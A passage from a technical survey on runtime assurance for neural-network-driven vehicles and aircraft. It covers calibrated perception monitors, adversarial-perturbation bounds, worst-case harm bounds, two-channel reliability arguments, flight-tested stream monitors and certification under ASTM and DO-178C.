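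The weaker promise can hold even when a monitor certifies many unsafe moments as safe. One of the safety conditions on the Waymo data held 96% of the time. The direct monitor certified it at 85% of all moments, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct, but it also certified 32% of the unsafe moments. The monitor with stored estimates certified 10% of them. The 90% promise still held because it concerns an average over all moments, and most moments are safe. Under the promise for whole drives, neither monitor certified an unsafe moment. A designer who calibrates on ordinary driving should therefore measure the error rate on unsafe moments separately, or calibrate on faults alone as Sinha and colleagues did.

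The Waymo test also provides little evidence about cameras. The traffic was real, but the images were small overhead drawings made from the recorded positions, so they contained no rain or glare.

### Acting on the riskiest state

A monitor can correct the estimate before it reaches the controller, instead of removing actions. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tried this on a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. Their module takes the perception networks' estimates of heading, lane position and distance, and produces a set of true states that could have produced those estimates. It then passes the riskiest state in the set to the controller. If the networks estimate the distance at 62 metres and the set runs from 45 to 70, the controller acts as if the distance were 45.

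The method is safe if the set always contains the true state and any action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. The second requirement is plausible for distance, because braking for a car at 45 metres is also safe if the car is at 70 metres. It is harder to meet for lane position when the set includes states near both edges of the lane, because steering away from one edge means steering towards the other.

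The team tested every combination of three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of which had fog and rain chosen to be difficult. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. With the networks alone, it was safe in nine, all under clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and with it the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

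In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the set at some point. Miao and colleagues trained another neural network on about 5,000 examples to build the sets, and did not use conformal calibration. In new scenarios the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Calibration could have raised this figure, but larger sets would have made the car more cautious.

The number of failures also varied by controller. One had nine, another had three, and the third was safe in every combination of track and weather. All three used the same perception networks, so the damage from a missed state seems to depend a good deal on how the controller responds to it. Designers may gain as much from a controller that better tolerates missed states as from a better set.

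### Small changes to the image

Calibration provides only a probability, but for one kind of error a monitor can calculate a set that is certain to contain the true state. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) consider an attacker who can change every pixel of the image by at most a small amount ε. Such changes can be invisible to a person and still greatly change a network's estimate.

At every step, GUARDIAN uses a verification tool of the kind described in the first section to calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's output for any image within ε of the current one. These images include the unaltered one. GUARDIAN then widens the bounds by the network's largest error on unaltered images, which engineers must establish beforehand. Suppose the bounds on the vehicle's distance to the obstacle are 55 and 70 metres, and the largest error on unaltered images is 3 metres. The obstacle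 is then between 52 and 73 metres away, so a vehicle that needs 30 metres to stop can continue.

The second stage is a safety filter. Before operation, engineers calculate from which states the aircraft can be kept on the runway whatever the disturbances. During operation, the filter passes on the controller's command if that command would keep the aircraft in one of those states from every point in the set. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the command that has the best worst-case result.

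Rober and colleagues tested this on an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway extending 10 metres to either side of the centreline. The attacker could change each pixel by 0.021, about 2% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway when there was no filter, but the filter kept it on. The team also simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the altered images, and all remained safe.

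For a few metres, the set of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge. The filter then commanded a full right turn, which was the safe direction for every position in the set. The proof requires that such a direction exist. If the set reached from one edge of the runway to the other, no turn would be safe for every position, and the monitor would have to brake instead. Part of this condition has to be checked during operation, because the size of the set depends on the image.

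The calculation took 0.032 seconds per step, well within the 0.1-second control cycle. But the images measured only 8 by 16 pixels, and the amount of computation grows with the size of the network. The other stage requires a grid over all states, which becomes impractical with more than a few state variables.

The largest practical limit is probably the error bound for unaltered images. An afternoon shadow or heavy rain changes many pixels by far more than 2%, and the NASA team's network was unreliable by early afternoon even without an attacker. Under these conditions, the true position can lie outside GUARDIAN's set, and the filter would not detect this. An alarm for unusual images, like the one Sinha and colleagues calibrated, could stop the aircraft, but its guarantee is also only probabilistic.

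## What can be guaranteed about a network nobody can inspect

Most of the checks in the previous section need new calibration whenever developers retrain the network, because they depend on how that particular network errs. A stronger guarantee would hold for any network. It helps to separate three claims about the vehicle:

- The network is correct: the distance it reports is close to the true one.
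- The executed actions are viable: every command that reaches the throttle and brakes leaves enough room for full braking.
- The whole system stays safe: the vehicle doesn't hit the obstacle.

The network might report that an obstacle is 80 metres away when it is 40 metres away, but the monitor brakes in time because of a radar reading. The network is then wrong, but every executed command is viable and the vehicle is safe. A correct network doesn't guarantee viable commands, since a faulty speed controller could respond to a correct reading with full throttle. The vehicle could also execute a command that isn't viable and still avoid a collision, perhaps because someone clears the road.

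An external monitor can't show that the network is correct, but it can support the claims about actions and safety. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" when it should move the other way. Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2025), adds that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence in a system, so engineers must thoroughly understand how its critical components work inside. Nobody understands the camera network that well, so the safety argument has to rest on other components.

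### A bound that holds for every network

Wan and colleagues proved a theorem about when this is possible. As before, the monitor certifies a set of actions at each step. If the primary component proposes an action in the set, the system executes it. Otherwise, the recovery function takes over. A setwise failure occurs when the set contains any nonviable action, even if the primary component doesn't propose it. The setwise risk is an upper limit on the probability of a setwise failure.

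Let αₜ be an upper limit on the probability of a setwise failure at step t, given everything the monitor has observed before that step. Let η be an upper limit on the probability that the design-time safety argument fails, for example because the recovery function doesn't work as engineers assumed. Then, over a run of T steps,

P(harm) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

This bound is the same for every primary component, even one that receives the true state, the sensor noise and the certified set as inputs and chooses its outputs to cause a crash. It also holds if engineers swap the component for another during a run.

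The proof starts with a run that has no setwise failure and in which the design-time argument holds. At each step, the system either executes an action from the certified set, where every action is viable, or switches to the recovery function while that function can still keep it safe. So no harm occurs, whatever the component proposes. Harm can occur only if there is a setwise failure at some step or the design-time argument fails. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which gives the bound.

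The network can still influence where the vehicle goes, including into conditions such as fog, where the sensors are less accurate. The limit αₜ must therefore hold after every possible history, including those that only a bad network would produce. Error rates measured on trips with one well-behaved network don't establish this, and a conformal set calibrated on such trips doesn't establish it by itself.

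Wan and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition on the certified set would be enough. If the set contains a nonviable action 5% of the time, a component that knows the true state can choose it every time, so the system executes a nonviable action 5% of the time. This part of the theorem concerns nonviable actions, not harm, because a nonviable action merely lacks a guarantee and may turn out to be harmless.

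### No way around the monitor

The proof assumes that every command passes through the monitor. Suppose a software fault lets one command in 10,000 reach the throttle unchecked. At ten commands a second, this happens about every 17 minutes, and the theorem places no limit on how dangerous those commands are. Someone therefore has to check the wiring and software between the network and the actuators as carefully as the monitor itself.

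A network can also bypass the monitor if reporting high confidence exempts it from certification. Sharing a processor with the monitor may create another bypass, because a network that uses too much computing time could delay the monitor beyond the Δ its switching threshold allows for.

The theorem also applies only when a single monitor controls every command. If separate monitors checked the steering and the brakes, each might lack information about what the other had permitted, and the designers would have to work out the risk again.

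### Why testing proposals one at a time fails

Suppose a monitor tests only the action that the network proposes, and wrongly accepts a nonviable action 5% of the time. The risk of using a nonviable action can exceed 5%, because many planners submit another proposal when the monitor rejects one, or generate dozens and use whichever passes.

In Wan and colleagues' example, every proposal is nonviable and the monitor checks each one with a separate noisy measurement. For the vehicle, the proposals might be different paths around the obstacle, each blocked by something else. The probability that at least one bad proposal passes after k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Retrying alone can therefore get a bad proposal past the monitor, without any deception by the planner.

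How fast the risk grows depends on how the errors are related. If all the proposals depend on a single radar reading, the test may be wrong about all of them or none, and the risk stays at 5%. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, and the risk grows by five percentage points with each try, reaching 50% after ten. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related could allow at most ten tries and make each test ten times stricter. That would restore the 5% limit but make the monitor reject more good proposals.

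A better solution is to compute the certified set once per step, before looking at any proposal. The monitor keeps a set of candidate states and certifies only actions that are viable in all of them. If the true state is among the candidates, every certified action is viable, and the planner can retry any number of times within that step without adding risk. But at the next step, the monitor takes a new measurement and may make a new error.

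### Adding up the risk over a trip

For a monitor of this kind, Wan and colleagues split the bound into three parts:

P(harm) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

**Estimation risk**, Γ, is the probability that the true state falls outside the candidate set at any time during the run. In the vehicle, this could happen if the radar overestimated the distance by more than the monitor allows for.

**Admission risk**, εₜ, is the probability at step t that the monitor certifies an action that is unviable in at least one candidate state. A monitor that simulates 1,000 random disturbances and certifies an action if none causes a collision may miss a dangerous disturbance, so its admission risk is above zero. If the monitor uses a fixed formula that is correct for every candidate, as in the stopping-distance check, the admission risk is zero. Wan and colleagues recommend using such a formula because it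 leaves the state estimate as the monitor's only statistical part.

**Design-time risk**, η, is the remaining risk that the system will be unsafe even if its actions are viable and its recovery function works. It might include the probability that the road is more slippery than the design assumes.

The candidate set must also contain the true values of all its variables at once. If an engineer estimates 13 independent variables and gives each a 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only about 51% of the time. Each interval has to extend to about 2.9 standard deviations, instead of 1.96, for all 13 to contain the true values 95% of the time.

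The number of steps matters even more. Suppose the admission risk is zero and the true state has at most a one-in-a-million chance of falling outside the candidate set at each step. At ten steps a second, the vehicle's monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so the bound from estimation alone grows by 3.6 percentage points an hour. After about 28 hours it exceeds 100% and provides no information. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one in a billion flight hours for failures that commercial aviation treats as extremely improbable. To meet that threshold over an hour, the monitor would need a risk of about 3 in 100 trillion per step.

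The sum can greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose the radar's only important error is a calibration offset that stays constant throughout a trip, and the offset exceeds the monitor's allowance on one trip in a million. The risk at any given step is one in a million, so adding up an hour of steps again gives 3.6%. But the excessive errors all occur on the same rare trips, so the risk for the whole trip is also one in a million. A limit on Γ accounts for this because it applies to the whole run.

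With independent errors, the sum is nearly exact, so a better guarantee for the whole run requires a larger margin. The radar in the earlier example had a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A margin of 9.5 metres keeps the risk of overestimating the distance by more than the margin to one in a million per reading. Keeping it to one in a million per hour takes about 13.1 metres. The extra 3.6 metres seem acceptable, but the Gaussian would have to be accurate for errors that occur in one reading in 36 billion. At ten readings a second, such an error occurs about once in 114 years of driving, so testing can't directly confirm that accuracy.

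Statisticians can build sets, called confidence sequences, that hold at every moment of a run simultaneously. Wan and colleagues caution that applying them to a moving system with hidden states requires further assumptions. If engineers can justify a physical limit on the sensor's error, they avoid this problem, because the candidate set then always contains the true state.

### A channel that may be perfect

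The bound from Wan and colleagues does not account for how good the network is. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to include the primary component's reliability. Its analysis starts from systems in which either of two channels can prevent an accident.

The work arose from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands to shut the reactor down. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut it down. If the simple system also failed once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the two figures to get a one-in-a-million chance of both failing together would understate the risk, because some demands are harder than others, and one that defeats the first system is more likely to defeat the second.

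Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. They call it perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates, and assign a probability q that it is imperfect. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. They then assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. This gives

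P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p × q.

Multiplying p and q is valid because whether the simple channel is perfect does not vary with the demand. If p and q are known, a failure of the complex channel on a particular demand gives no information about whether the simple channel is perfect.

Assessors have to estimate p and q, and their estimates may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood a requirement that both channels share. Littlewood and Rushby account for this with a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels. The bound becomes C + (1 − C)pq, if C covers all the dependence between the assessor's beliefs.

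They consider C = 10⁻⁵, p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻² plausible for a well-designed system. The bound is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of it comes from C, so even if better engineering reduced p and q to 10⁻⁴ each, the bound would fall only to about 10⁻⁵. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) returned to the links between assessors' beliefs, a problem that the simple product leaves open.

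A runtime monitor differs slightly from a shutdown system because the primary component works continuously. Let F be the rate at which the primary component would violate a safety property without the monitor, q the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M the rate of undetected violations caused by mechanisms the component and monitor share, such as sensors. The rate of undetected violations is at most M + Fq. Suppose the example vehicle would cause a collision every 1,000 hours without a monitor, the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and shared sensors contribute 10⁻⁷ per hour. The bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one collision in 900,000 hours.

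Since F describes the network, developers have to estimate it again after retraining. Even if they know nothing about the new network, the probability that the monitor ever misses a violation is at most q, apart from shared mechanisms, because a perfect monitor never misses one. But a design fault would be present in every vehicle that uses the monitor, so a q of one in 1,000 means a one-in-1,000 chance that the whole fleet has a faulty monitor, not that one vehicle in 1,000 has one.

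### When a better network makes the system less safe

Engineers may want to replace q with something easier to measure, such as the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor fails to prevent a crash. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tests whether this share stays the same when the network changes.

The team saved a learned driving controller at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. A separate lidar monitor, which used no machine learning, could trigger emergency braking. They first recorded each trip without the monitor. If a trip ended in a crash, they replayed it with emergency braking available for the last two seconds. The next table compares two versions of the controller in heavier traffic.

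| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the later version had 26% fewer crashes than the earlier one, but with the monitor it had 18% more. It had apparently learned to handle many of the situations the monitor could also handle, so a larger share of its remaining errors were ones the monitor couldn't correct. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's success rate had stayed the same would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

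The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues shows that a safety argument can't simply assume the effect won't occur. They say it doesn't establish how common the effect is, and the cars in it crashed far more often than any real product would.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Wan and colleagues, which gives an upper bound on the rate of harm for the worst possible network. Changing the network can raise or lower the actual rate below that bound. But the theorem requires a certified set that is sound for every network, and the lidar monitor had no such guarantee. Littlewood and Rushby's bound doesn't help either. A monitor that has already missed crashes is certainly imperfect (q = 1), which makes the bound no lower than the crash rate without a monitor.

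Developers can retrain a network without repeating the safety argument only if the monitor's soundness doesn't depend on the network. If their evidence for the monitor is that it prevented 75% of crashes in testing, they need to test the whole system again after every retraining.

### Checking safety certificates during operation

The design-time argument behind η often relies on a certificate, a function of the state that meets conditions which together imply safety. The control barrier function from the section on switching is an example. It must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it must not fall fast enough to cross zero. For complicated systems, developers may train a neural network as the certificate, and then someone has to verify that network as well.

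In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify the certificate while the system runs, and only for the states it might soon enter. Their monitor treats the controller as a black box but needs a model of the system and the limits on the controller's commands. At each step, it calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a fixed time. If that region contains an unsafe state, the monitor looks for the boundary where the certificate is zero and checks the conditions there. The type of network they use divides the state space into pieces on which its output is linear, so checking a piece only requires solving linear inequalities.

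The check must finish early enough for the recovery function to act. Suppose a new observation arrives every 0.1 seconds and the recovery function needs 3 seconds' warning. Each check must then look 3.2 seconds ahead and finish within 0.1 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds cover the time this check and the next one may take. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a positive result guarantees that the certificate's conditions will hold on the system's path for the next 3 seconds.

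One test of the monitor used a simulated satellite approaching another, a system with six state variables. For one certificate, with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verification tool had not finished after two hours. The monitor found violations of its conditions in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Checking further ahead covers more states, including some that the satellite would never have entered, so the 164 runs were not necessarily all heading for an accident.

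On average, the checks took less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and a low average doesn't ensure that. Henzinger and colleagues note that the monitor may have to check many more pieces near the certificate's boundary, where a late result would matter most. A designer could treat a late check as a failed one and switch to the recovery function.

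The region of reachable states also comes from a model, which may be wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of such errors in the system's actual behaviour. Its certificates are for systems with random disturbances, and each certificate's value must fall on average by at least a certain amount per step. A single increase is therefore not evidence of a problem, and the monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps.

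The monitor tests the model by placing imaginary bets. In one example, a robot either moves 0.01 units towards its target or slips back by the same distance. According to the model, it slips a quarter of the time. Suppose the monitor starts with 1 unit of money, multiplies it by 1.375 after each slip, and multiplies it by 0.875 after each forward step. If the model is right, the average factor is exactly 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. If the robot slips half the time, the money typically grows to 20 units within about 32 steps.

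The monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 20 times the starting value. By Ville's inequality, money that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that level, so the probability of any false alarm is at most 5% for the whole run, however long it lasts. With a separate 5% test at every step, the monitor would almost certainly raise a false alarm within minutes.

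This limits false alarms but not missed violations. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's commands by 5%, which violated the certificate's condition throughout each run. Each of their three versions of the monitor missed the violation in more than half of 50 runs. When they weakened the commands by 20%, all three versions detected it every time, but typically after 1,300 to 2,300 observations, which would take two to four minutes at ten observations a second. Such a monitor could alert a vehicle's operator that the brakes have become weaker than modeled, but it would be far too slow to trigger braking for an obstacle.

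### Outside the guarantee

Every guarantee in this section covers only the hazards that someone wrote down. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. As Littlewood and Rushby recount, the computer that controlled the movement of fuel between tanks was giving the right commands, but a fault kept those commands from reaching the pumps. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed.

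Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check properties from the safety case for the whole system, such as the distribution of fuel between tanks, rather than the requirements of individual components. Checking the fuel distribution would probably have triggered an alarm much earlier. However, someone still has to think of the property to check. Because some doubt about such high-level questions always remains, British assessors often refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system.

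Safety guarantees also depend on the physical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from that model. The slippery road in the section on switching was an example. A designer can include a range of braking strengths in the model, but the guarantee then covers only that range.

A safety guarantee does not ensure that the network performs its task well. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that warns about every input makes any network safe but reduces its performance. The bound from Wan and colleagues would also stay the same if developers installed a much worse network.

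Needless switching can also cause harm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor in the aircraft's electronics treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset a data connection, and the main cockpit displays went blank for a while. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there, because the sign of a fault was so unreliable and a reset could do so much damage.

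For the vehicle, the corresponding risk is a rear-end collision, which the theorem covers only if the safe set includes the gap to the following car. Suppose the monitor brakes needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a rear-end collision. This adds 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, about nine times the bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ calculated earlier for violations that the monitor misses. At these rates, reducing false alarms would prevent more collisions than making the monitor more likely to be perfect.

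## Building, testing and certifying the monitor

The bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ violations per hour in the last section assumed only a one in 1,000 chance that the vehicle's monitor is imperfect. A correct specification is not enough to justify that probability, because the software may not do what the specification requires, data may arrive late or in the wrong units, and the monitor may slow down the systems it is meant to protect.

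### From specification to software

The tools for RTLola, the stream language introduced earlier, first draw a graph of the specification with an arrow from each stream to the streams it uses. In the vehicle's braking check, the trigger uses the stopping distance, which uses the speed, which uses the wheel sensor. As Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues explain in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, the tools use this graph to find an order in which to calculate the streams. If the streams in a loop all depend on each other's current values, no order works, and the tools do not generate a monitor. Otherwise, they sort the streams into layers, so that the monitor calculates the speed before the stopping distance, whatever order the engineer wrote them in. The tools also use the graph to calculate the memory bound described earlier.

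An engineer can test the specification on recorded data and then compile it into a C or Rust program, or into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip with configurable wiring. Schirmer and colleagues describe a compiler that generates annotated Rust code. A verification tool can use the annotations to prove that the code matches the specification. The proof covers only the translation, so it would not reveal a wrong threshold in the specification.

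### Connecting the monitor without disturbing the system

The same monitor has to run in several environments during development, and each delivers data in a different form. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes three years of work with Volocopter, a German maker of electric multi-rotor aircraft. The team's monitors read text files to analyse old flights and received network messages during a test flight. The team kept the generated monitor unchanged and put a conversion layer around it. One part of the layer fetches the next message and another extracts the values the monitor needs. Two similar parts convert the monitor's verdicts and send them out. When the layer starts, it checks that the messages can supply every input in the specification, so a missing signal shows up before take-off.

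This check does not establish that a value means what the specification assumes. If a radar reports feet and the vehicle's monitor expects metres, an obstacle 30 metres away appears to be 98 metres away. The conversion code therefore needs evidence that it is correct as strong as the evidence for the monitor, even though it is the part that changes from one environment to the next.

Reading the data also takes computing time. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2017), in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, measured the effect on ARTIS, a family of unmanned research aircraft at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They ran monitors on a flight computer during simulated missions. The computer's navigation, control and mission software each ran 50 times a second, and the measured rates stayed at 50.0 with three monitors running. When the monitors saved up 100 readings and processed them all at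 once, the rates shifted to between 50.1 and 50.3, which the team describes as a slight effect.

These are averages, so they reveal little about the worst delay. If the aircraft's controller missed one cycle in 2,000, or one every 40 seconds, the average would be 49.975 Hz, which rounds to 50.0.

A later DLR monitor avoids the competition for computing time by running on an FPGA, which shares neither processor nor memory with the flight software. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) connected it to the aircraft's data logger, which already collected most of the data the monitor needed. They compiled three specifications, and each needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 2.1 watts. Engineers know these figures before the flight, so they can make sure the monitor won't run out of memory during it.

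A check for missing data must run on a timer, and over this connection the monitor could report the result of a timed check only after the next message arrived from the aircraft. Normally this adds a short delay. But if all messages stopped, the monitor would detect the loss and have no way to report it, so a monitor that is supposed to take control needs its own connection to the switch.

Isolated hardware prevents only accidental interference. Once a monitor can select the recovery function, each false alarm disturbs the aircraft, however little memory and power the monitor uses.

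### What the aircraft monitors did

The DLR team tested the FPGA monitor on recordings from superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter, replayed with the original timing. In one mission the helicopter crossed a virtual fence 12 times, and the monitor detected every crossing. In another recording, people pushed an aircraft around an enclosed yard whose walls reflected the GPS signals, causing speed errors of up to 1.5 metres per second. The monitor raised 113 alarms about the GPS alone and 36 because the GPS disagreed with the motion sensors. Many of the 113 had a common cause, such as too few satellites. The paper doesn't report how many alarms were false, and it was published before the flight test.

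One of its sample checks would probably raise many false alarms. It adds up acceleration over the whole mission to get a position, and reports a violation if this differs from the GPS position by more than half a metre. As in the runway-taxiing case, a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared would cause that difference within ten seconds. The full specification compares ten-second averages instead, which keeps old errors from building up.

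The Volocopter monitors ran during flights of the VoloDrone, a cargo aircraft that carries up to 200 kilograms. They ran in the ground station and reported to the remote pilot. One identified the current phase of flight, and another monitored the virtual fence and estimated how soon the aircraft might cross it. Some of the project's other monitors were tested only in simulation or on test hardware. The 2024 paper by Baumeister and colleagues gives no rates of missed or false alarms, and it leaves automatic reactions to future work. A monitor on the ground also depends on the radio link, so it would need to move on board before it could be trusted to react.

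R2U2, the temporal-logic monitor from earlier sections, has run on more varied machines. Schirmer and colleagues list NASA's Swift, an electric aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan, the humanoid robot Robonaut2, and software for the Lunar Gateway space station. On Swift, the monitor checked whether the aircraft followed flight rules and whether its sensors agreed. A statistical model used the monitor's verdicts to estimate the system's health.

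None of these monitors supervised a neural network. The table adds two systems from earlier sections that could take control.

| System | What it supervised | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| RTLola on DLR aircraft | Sensors, flight software, virtual fence | Report |
| RTLola on the VoloDrone | Flight phase, virtual fence | Warn the remote pilot |
| R2U2 on NASA platforms | Sensors, commands, flight rules | Report on system health |
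| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | A human pilot | Fly the recovery manoeuvre |
| Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration | A neural network | Slow or halt the aircraft |

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) confirms that the F-16 system contains no machine learning. So the best operational record of a monitor that takes control comes from an aircraft without a neural network, and the case with a neural network is a demonstration. The DLR, Volocopter and NASA work is good evidence that engineers can generate a monitor and fit it into a real machine, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such a monitor would catch a network's errors in time.

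### Where the monitor applies

Before testing, the designer has to say where the monitor is supposed to work. ASTM requires designers to calculate this coverage in three parts. Monitor coverage, D_M, contains all the operating points at which evidence from the design stage shows that at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. Recovery coverage, D_RF, which the first section introduced, contains those at which at least one recovery function works. The coverage of the whole system is the overlap:

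D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF.

The designer must also ensure that the system operates only inside D_RTA.

Suppose the vehicle has a lidar monitor that works up to 75 metres in clear weather and a radar monitor that works up to 40 metres in any weather. Full braking is the only recovery function, and engineers have shown that it achieves 6 metres per second squared on dry and damp roads. With the delay and error allowances from the section on switching, the stopping threshold reaches 75 metres at about 27 metres per second and 40 metres at about 18.7, so these are the vehicle's maximum speeds in clear weather and fog respectively. On ice it has no coverage at any speed because the brakes do not achieve the assumed deceleration, even though the monitors still work.

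A vehicle that enters a fog bank at 25 metres per second leaves its coverage even if the network has no fault. The monitor therefore needs a function that measures visibility and slows the vehicle before it reaches the fog, and this function needs the same evidence as the rest of the monitor.

The formula also leaves out time. A point counts as covered if a monitor detects the problem there and a recovery function works there, even if detection comes too late for the recovery. ASTM covers timing in a separate requirement to account for every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery. A stricter definition would count a point only if the monitor detects the problem while the system is still in the recoverable set.

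### An order for the tests

ASTM's requirements are not a test procedure. The Volocopter team tested its monitors first on log files, then in simulation, then on the aircraft's hardware with simulated surroundings, and finally in flight. Each later stage exposed timing effects that the previous one could not. For the vehicle, a designer could combine these stages with ASTM's requirements as follows.

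1. Inject faults into recorded drives. Add 50 metres to the network's distance, freeze it, delay it or remove it. Then do the same to the trusted parts by disconnecting the radar, stopping the monitor and jamming the switch, because ASTM requires designers to detect and handle those failures too.

2. Count missed alarms and false alarms separately. If the monitor misses nothing in 300 independent dangerous runs, the designer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such cases. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs, and replaying one drive many times doesn't make the runs independent. ASTM recommends writing an acceptable false-alarm rate into the system's specification. To support a rate of one per 100 hours with the same confidence, the vehicle needs about 300 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm.

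3. Measure the longest delay on the real hardware, from the moment the radar receives an echo to the moment the brakes reach full force, while the other software is as busy as it can get. The example allows 0.3 seconds, including the interval between checks. The longest delay in a test may not be the longest possible, so the designer also needs an analysis of the software's worst-case running time.

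4. Force the monitor to switch at the last permitted moment. On a test track with a soft obstacle, replace the network with a program that always commands full throttle. The brakes should then take hold close to the edge of the recoverable set. If the vehicle reaches the 44.5-metre threshold at 20 metres per second and the radar is accurate, it should stop with at least 2 metres to spare. If only 1 metre remains, the delay may be about 0.03 seconds longer than assumed, or the braking about 0.17 metres per second squared weaker.

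5. Test the way back. ASTM requires the monitor to support switches from the primary component to a recovery function, between recovery functions, and back to the primary component. None of them may cause a harmful jolt, and the system should not alternate rapidly between sources.

The forced switches must eventually take place on a real vehicle. With a one-cycle prediction, the delivery robot in the section on switching passed every simulated run but failed badly in reality.

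After developers retrain the network, the results of the forced switches remain valid because the network was not involved in them. The old false-alarm rate no longer applies, because it depends on how close to the threshold the network drives. The missed-alarm rate still applies only if the monitor is sound for every network, as in the last section.

### How the burden of evidence shifts

Aviation guidance already allows designers to pair a main function at level A, the strictest, with an independent backup at level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest that designers could reverse the levels when the main function is a neural network, so that the backup has level A. The backup would then need the most evidence, although it seldom runs, and the network would need much less.

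Torens and colleagues agree that most of the certification work in runtime assurance falls on the monitor and the logic that decides when to switch. They examine only the monitor and leave the decision logic for later. Their example monitor compares the positions that other aircraft broadcast with data from its own aircraft's surveillance sensor. It supervises a function that warns the pilot about traffic, which they treat as a black box, though it need not contain a neural network. If the data fail the check, the monitor limits the advice that reaches the pilot, for example to climbing and descending, so the design has no separate recovery function.

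The study goes through 16 objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software guidance, and explains how an RTLola monitor could meet each one. The English requirements count as high-level requirements and the RTLola equations as low-level ones. Each requirement has an identifier that the compiler copies into the Rust code, so a reviewer can trace the requirement from the English text to the program. A manufacturer could also qualify the compiler as a trusted tool, which might save work later, but the study has people review and test the generated code like any other code.

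Their printed example shows why the review matters. One requirement is that beyond 14 nautical miles, the error in an aircraft's bearing must not exceed 0.8 degrees. The corresponding RTLola condition is true when the error exceeds 0.8 degrees, and the alarm goes off when the condition is false. The monitor would therefore raise the alarm only when the error is within the limit.

The excerpt of generated code contains a different mistake. The specification takes the arctangent of a fraction, but the code subtracts an arctangent from a fraction. At 14 nautical miles it gives about −1.55 radians instead of 0.014. Both mistakes may have arisen during the paper's preparation. Still, the identifiers match throughout, and for several objectives the study's only argument is that automatic compilation ensures compliance. A reviewer could catch the coding error by comparing the code with the comment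 above it, which quotes the correct formula. A recorded flight with one known bad bearing would expose the reversed alarm.

In the United States, military aircraft have to meet the airworthiness criteria in a handbook called MIL-HDBK-516C. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, studied how a neural-network controller could meet them if a safety filter corrects its commands. The handbook implicitly assumes the argument

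controller verified + vehicle verified → aircraft safe.

With a filter, this becomes

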